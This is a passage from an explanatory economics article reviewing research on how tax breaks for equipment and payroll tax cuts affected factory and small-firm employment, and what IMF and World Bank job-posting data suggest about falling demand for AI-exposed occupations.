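Garrett and colleagues also estimate that bonus depreciation created 6.24 million jobs at a cost of $20,000 to $50,000 each, far less than the $162,851 per job that Acemoglu and colleagues calculated for capital tax cuts. But the estimate adds up differences between counties, so a job that moved from one county to another would count as new. The total would also be 5.7 percent of US employment in 2001, which is hard to believe for a policy that made new equipment only about 2.25 percent cheaper. Garrett and colleagues caution that their method cannot show whether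 national employment rose or fell.

### Factories that bought more machines and hired more people

Curtis and colleagues used confidential Census Bureau records to follow individual factories from 1997 to 2011. They compared the third of factories that stood to gain most from bonus depreciation with the other two-thirds. These are the differences that opened up between the two groups:

| Outcome | Factories that gained most, relative to the rest |
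|---|---|
| Yearly investment | +15.8% |
| Capital stock | +7.8% |
| Total employment | +9.5% |
| Production workers | +11.5% |
| Other workers | +8.1% |
| Average earnings | −2.7% |

These gains are relative, and US manufacturing was losing jobs at the time, so the tax break may have saved more jobs than it created. For example, if one factory goes from 100 workers to 80 and another goes from 100 to about 88, the second has a relative gain of 9.5 percent even though it cut about 12 jobs.

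Average earnings fell because the factories hired more young and less educated workers, not because they paid the same kind of worker less. Curtis and colleagues found no rise in average earnings or productivity, although supporters of expensing predict higher wages as well as more jobs. But if investment raised wages at every factory, a comparison between factories would not show it.

Cheaper machines affect staffing in two ways. A factory may replace people with machines, which economists call the substitution effect. Its costs also fall, so it can sell more and needs more of everything, including people. Curtis and colleagues estimate that this scale effect raised the use of all inputs by 10 percent. Production jobs grew by more than that, which suggests that machines and production workers complement each other. Other factory jobs, such as office work, grew by about 2 percentage points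 less than the scale effect alone would have produced, so machines probably replaced some of that work.

The researchers express this as an elasticity of substitution between workers and machines, which is −0.44 for production workers and 0.73 for all other workers. A negative elasticity means that firms tend to use more workers when they use more machines.

The scale effect is surprisingly large. If equipment makes up a fifth of a factory's costs, a 2.25 percent discount lowers its total costs by less than half a percent, and few factories could sell 10 percent more because of that. The cash that firms saved in tax may be part of the explanation. Earlier research by Eric Zwick and James Mahon found that the break had especially large effects on investment at small firms and at firms that saved tax immediately. Curtis and colleagues extended their model to include this effect and got similar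 elasticities.

Employment also rose by more than the capital stock, so capital per worker fell slightly, relative to other factories, at those with the bigger discount on machines. This is odd, because such a discount should raise capital per worker, but the difference may be statistical noise.

### Small firms with fewer routine workers

Tuzel and Zhang studied Section 179 of the US tax code, which lets firms immediately deduct the cost of equipment and software, up to a yearly limit. Firms that invest heavily lose the deduction, so in practice it is for small businesses. Congress raised the federal limit from $24,000 in 2002 to $500,000 in 2010. Only some states adopted the higher limits for their own taxes.

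Tuzel and Zhang compared small firms in states that raised their limits with similar firms in states that did not. They then checked whether larger firms, which were not eligible, showed the same difference. This second check would reveal whether a state had raised its limit during a boom, when both small and large firms would have been hiring.

The detailed figures come from an earlier draft, Tuzel and Zhang (2018), which used government records on more than 800 occupations at 1.2 million workplaces. When a state raised its limit by $250,000, eligible firms cut routine jobs by 6 percent over the next three years. Routine jobs, such as bank teller, assembly line worker and tax preparer, follow set procedures. The number of skilled jobs, such as manager and engineer, rose by about 3.5 percent. The number of low-skilled jobs that are not routine, such as driver and janitor, did not change.

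Changes of this size can easily cancel out. Suppose a group of small firms employs 350 routine workers, 600 skilled workers and 50 others. A 6 percent cut removes 21 routine jobs, and a 3.5 percent increase adds 21 skilled ones. Total employment stays at 1,000, so anyone looking only at the total would miss both changes. The 21 people who lost routine jobs are probably not the 21 hired as managers and engineers, although the data do not track individual workers.

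In the published version, Tuzel and Zhang report that firms hired skilled workers immediately but cut routine jobs after a delay of up to two years. A government that evaluated the policy after one year would have seen only the hiring.

Here too, the response is large relative to the incentive. Suppose a state taxes profits at 6 percent and a firm spends $250,000 on equipment. At an interest rate of 8 percent, deducting the cost at once instead of over five years is worth about $3,000, or 1.2 percent of the price. Tuzel and Zhang point out that small firms often have trouble borrowing and so value cash today much more than cash later. But the same increase in the limit raised the number of computers by only 1.7 percent, so if the estimate for routine jobs is right, firms must also have bought other equipment or reorganized their work.

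The two sets of results can't be fully reconciled by a rise in total employment that leaves routine workers worse off, because Tuzel and Zhang count assembly line workers as routine, and production workers gained most in Curtis and colleagues' study. Differences in equipment may explain some of the conflict. A factory that adds a press needs someone to run it, while a small office that installs accounting software may need fewer bookkeepers.

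Even within manufacturing, the evidence is mixed. Eric Ohrn, who worked on both studies of bonus depreciation, also examined the versions that individual states adopted and found that they raised investment but not employment, as Garrett and colleagues report. Carlianne Patrick of Georgia State University found that the grants and low-interest loans local governments use to attract firms favor capital over jobs, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Non-tax incentives for business growth promote capital investment over jobs*.

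### When labor becomes cheaper instead

If taxes on labor push firms toward machines, cutting those taxes should make firms buy fewer machines. Sweden provided a test when it roughly halved the payroll tax that employers paid on young workers, in steps in 2007 and 2009. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim studied the results in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (2019) by comparing young workers with slightly older ones who did not qualify, and firms that employed many young people with firms that employed few.

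The share of young people with jobs rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. Firms with many young workers increased their capital, employment, sales and profits. Cheaper labor thus led Swedish firms to use more capital, just as cheaper machines led American factories to employ more people. In both cases, growth seems to have mattered more than any switch between people and machines. The Swedish figures do not show which machines the firms bought, so some of the new equipment may still have replaced workers.

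The study also provides evidence on who bears payroll taxes. The cut did not raise young people's take-home pay relative to that of slightly older workers, as it should have if employers had been passing the tax on to young workers through lower pay. However, the firms that saved most raised pay for all their staff, young and old, so workers got part of the benefit. The clerk example's assumption that the insurer bears the whole payroll tax is therefore too strong, as is the claim that workers bear all of it.

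Curtis and colleagues also found that a tax break on machines raised investment more where labor was cheaper. They measured labor costs by whether a factory was unionized, whether its state had laws that weaken unions, and how much local employers competed for workers. If firms bought machines mainly to avoid expensive workers, the tax break should have had its largest effect where labor cost most.

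Evidence from elsewhere in Europe is similar. In Finland, firms that received a technology subsidy bought more advanced equipment and also hired more people, according to research that Curtis and colleagues cite. Tuzel and Zhang note that a British tax break for small firms that bought computers and communications equipment mainly helped people in nonroutine work. In China, investment rose strongly after a reform of value-added tax, according to research that Garrett and colleagues cite, but that doesn't show what happened to workers.

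### How automation can create jobs at one firm and destroy them at another

A firm can automate and hire at the same time. Suppose a factory needs 100 people to make 1,000 parts a day. New machines cut the labor needed per part by 20 percent, and lower prices raise sales by 30 percent. The factory now needs 104 people to make 1,300 parts a day.

If half of the extra sales come from a rival that still makes parts the old way, the rival sells 150 fewer parts a day and loses 15 jobs. A study comparing the two factories would conclude that automation was good for employment, even though together they lost 11 jobs. Curtis and colleagues cite research that fits this pattern. Individual firms tend to employ more people after they adopt robots, but local areas can lose jobs as business moves away from firms that rely more on labor.

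This problem affects some of the tax studies more than others. Factories in the same industry generally buy similar equipment, so close competitors usually got about the same benefit from bonus depreciation. Curtis and colleagues also found similar effects in state-level industry data, which include factories that opened or closed. The gains are therefore unlikely to have come mainly from direct competitors in the United States, but they could have come from other industries or from abroad.

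Tuzel and Zhang's comparison is more vulnerable to bias because small firms that get the tax break may take customers from larger firms that do not. This would make the effect on total employment look better than it was. Tuzel and Zhang also leave out jobs at suppliers in other states, which would make the effect look worse than it was. They decline to draw conclusions about the whole economy.

The total matters most to a finance ministry, but none of the three US studies measures it directly. A worker at risk cares more about whether new jobs appear nearby and require skills that he or she has. The lower earnings per worker in the counties that gained most and the loss of routine jobs at small firms are better evidence on that question than any estimate of the total.

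### The 10 percent fall in demand for AI-exposed workers

Georgieva wrote that employers' demand in Asia and the Pacific had fallen about 10 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI. She was citing the second chapter, on labor markets, of the IMF's regional outlook, published the same day as her article. *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* (Lee 2026), a summary in Korean, describes how the IMF arrived at the figure.

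IMF economists collected about 40 million online job postings from 19 Asian economies, with monthly data up to April 2026. They ranked occupations by how well AI can imitate the abilities each one requires. They compared postings for occupations more and less exposed to AI in the same country, industry and month, allowing for whether people could do the job from home. Postings for the two groups moved almost together until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and a gap became clear in 2024 and 2025.

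Employer demand in more exposed occupations fell by nearly 10 percent relative to less exposed ones, according to webindia123's *AI reshapes labour demand across Asia, posing challenges for job creation* (2026). Georgieva's wording makes it easy to miss that the fall is relative. If postings for less exposed jobs rose from 100 to 120 and those for exposed jobs from 100 to 108, the relative fall would be 10 percent, although both had grown. The figure also covers new openings, not existing jobs. This helps explain how Georgieva could report both weaker demand and no apparent impact on the job market in the same article.

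The gap has stopped widening. According to Lee, it appeared when AI could complete tasks that take a person about an hour, and was no larger once AI could handle a day's work. Around 6 percent of firms ask for AI skills in their job postings, and their demand for workers has grown faster than other firms', even in occupations highly exposed to AI. As with robots, this may mean that AI helps firms expand, that these firms are taking business from others, or that growing firms are quicker to try AI.

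Georgieva does not attribute the fall to taxes, and the comparison is unlikely to show whether they caused it. A country's payroll tax and depreciation rules generally apply to both groups of occupations, so comparing the groups within one country and month largely cancels out the effects of those rules. Taxes could still matter if they made employers in some countries quicker to replace exposed workers. To test that, researchers would have to check whether the gap is wider in countries that tax labor heavily and software lightly.

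The fall may not be entirely due to AI either. Lee notes that interest rates were high and economies were slowing in 2024 and 2025, which could have hit some exposed occupations harder than others. Online postings also miss much of the informal work that is common in poorer countries.

Other studies of job postings had similar results. Economists at the World Bank and AMRO, a research organization that monitors East Asian economies, examined 555 million postings from 84 countries and found a relative decline of 5.8 percent in high-income countries (*Who Takes the Hit?*, AMRO, 2026). In South Asia, the drop came mainly from jobs that AI is more likely to replace than to assist, such as accountant, proofreader and software developer. Call center work is much more like the claims clerk's job than factory work is, and demand for call center agents fell 24 percent relative to machine operators,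 according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*

### Whether the evidence from factories applies to AI

The reassuring results for factories depend on the scale effect, which may be much weaker for an insurer. Suppose AI takes over 30 percent of the work on each claim. The insurer would then need 43 percent more claims to keep all its clerks busy. If handling claims accounts for 10 percent of the price of a policy and AI cuts that cost by a fifth, the insurer can lower its premiums by 2 percent, which will bring in far less than 43 percent more business.

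Some services may respond to automation more like factories do. If software became much cheaper to write, firms might order far more of it and still need many programmers. Job postings for software developers in South Asia have fallen, which suggests that any extra demand has not yet been enough to protect new hiring there.

The effect also depends on the kind of worker. Curtis and colleagues found that machines complemented production workers but replaced some of the work of other staff, whose numbers rose only because the factories grew so much. AI mostly affects non-production work. If the same pattern held in an office that did not expand, a tax break on equipment would reduce employment. However, the estimate covers factory equipment between 2001 and 2011. Software that can handle a claim from start to finish might replace far more people than that equipment did.

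The older studies are also a limited guide to AI because they measure how firms responded to cheaper equipment that they bought themselves. An insurer that subscribes to an AI service benefits from faster depreciation only indirectly, so tax breaks for data centers may affect its staffing less than the factory studies suggest, whether the effect is good or bad.

Bonus depreciation was supposed to be temporary in its early years, when employment gains were largest. If Garrett and colleagues are right about why the gains stopped, firms may respond to the permanent version enacted in July 2025 as they did after 2008, by planning for more machines and fewer additional workers. The cuts in routine jobs that Tuzel and Zhang found took up to two years to appear, so if the new law causes similar cuts, employment figures for 2025 and 2026 would probably miss many of them.
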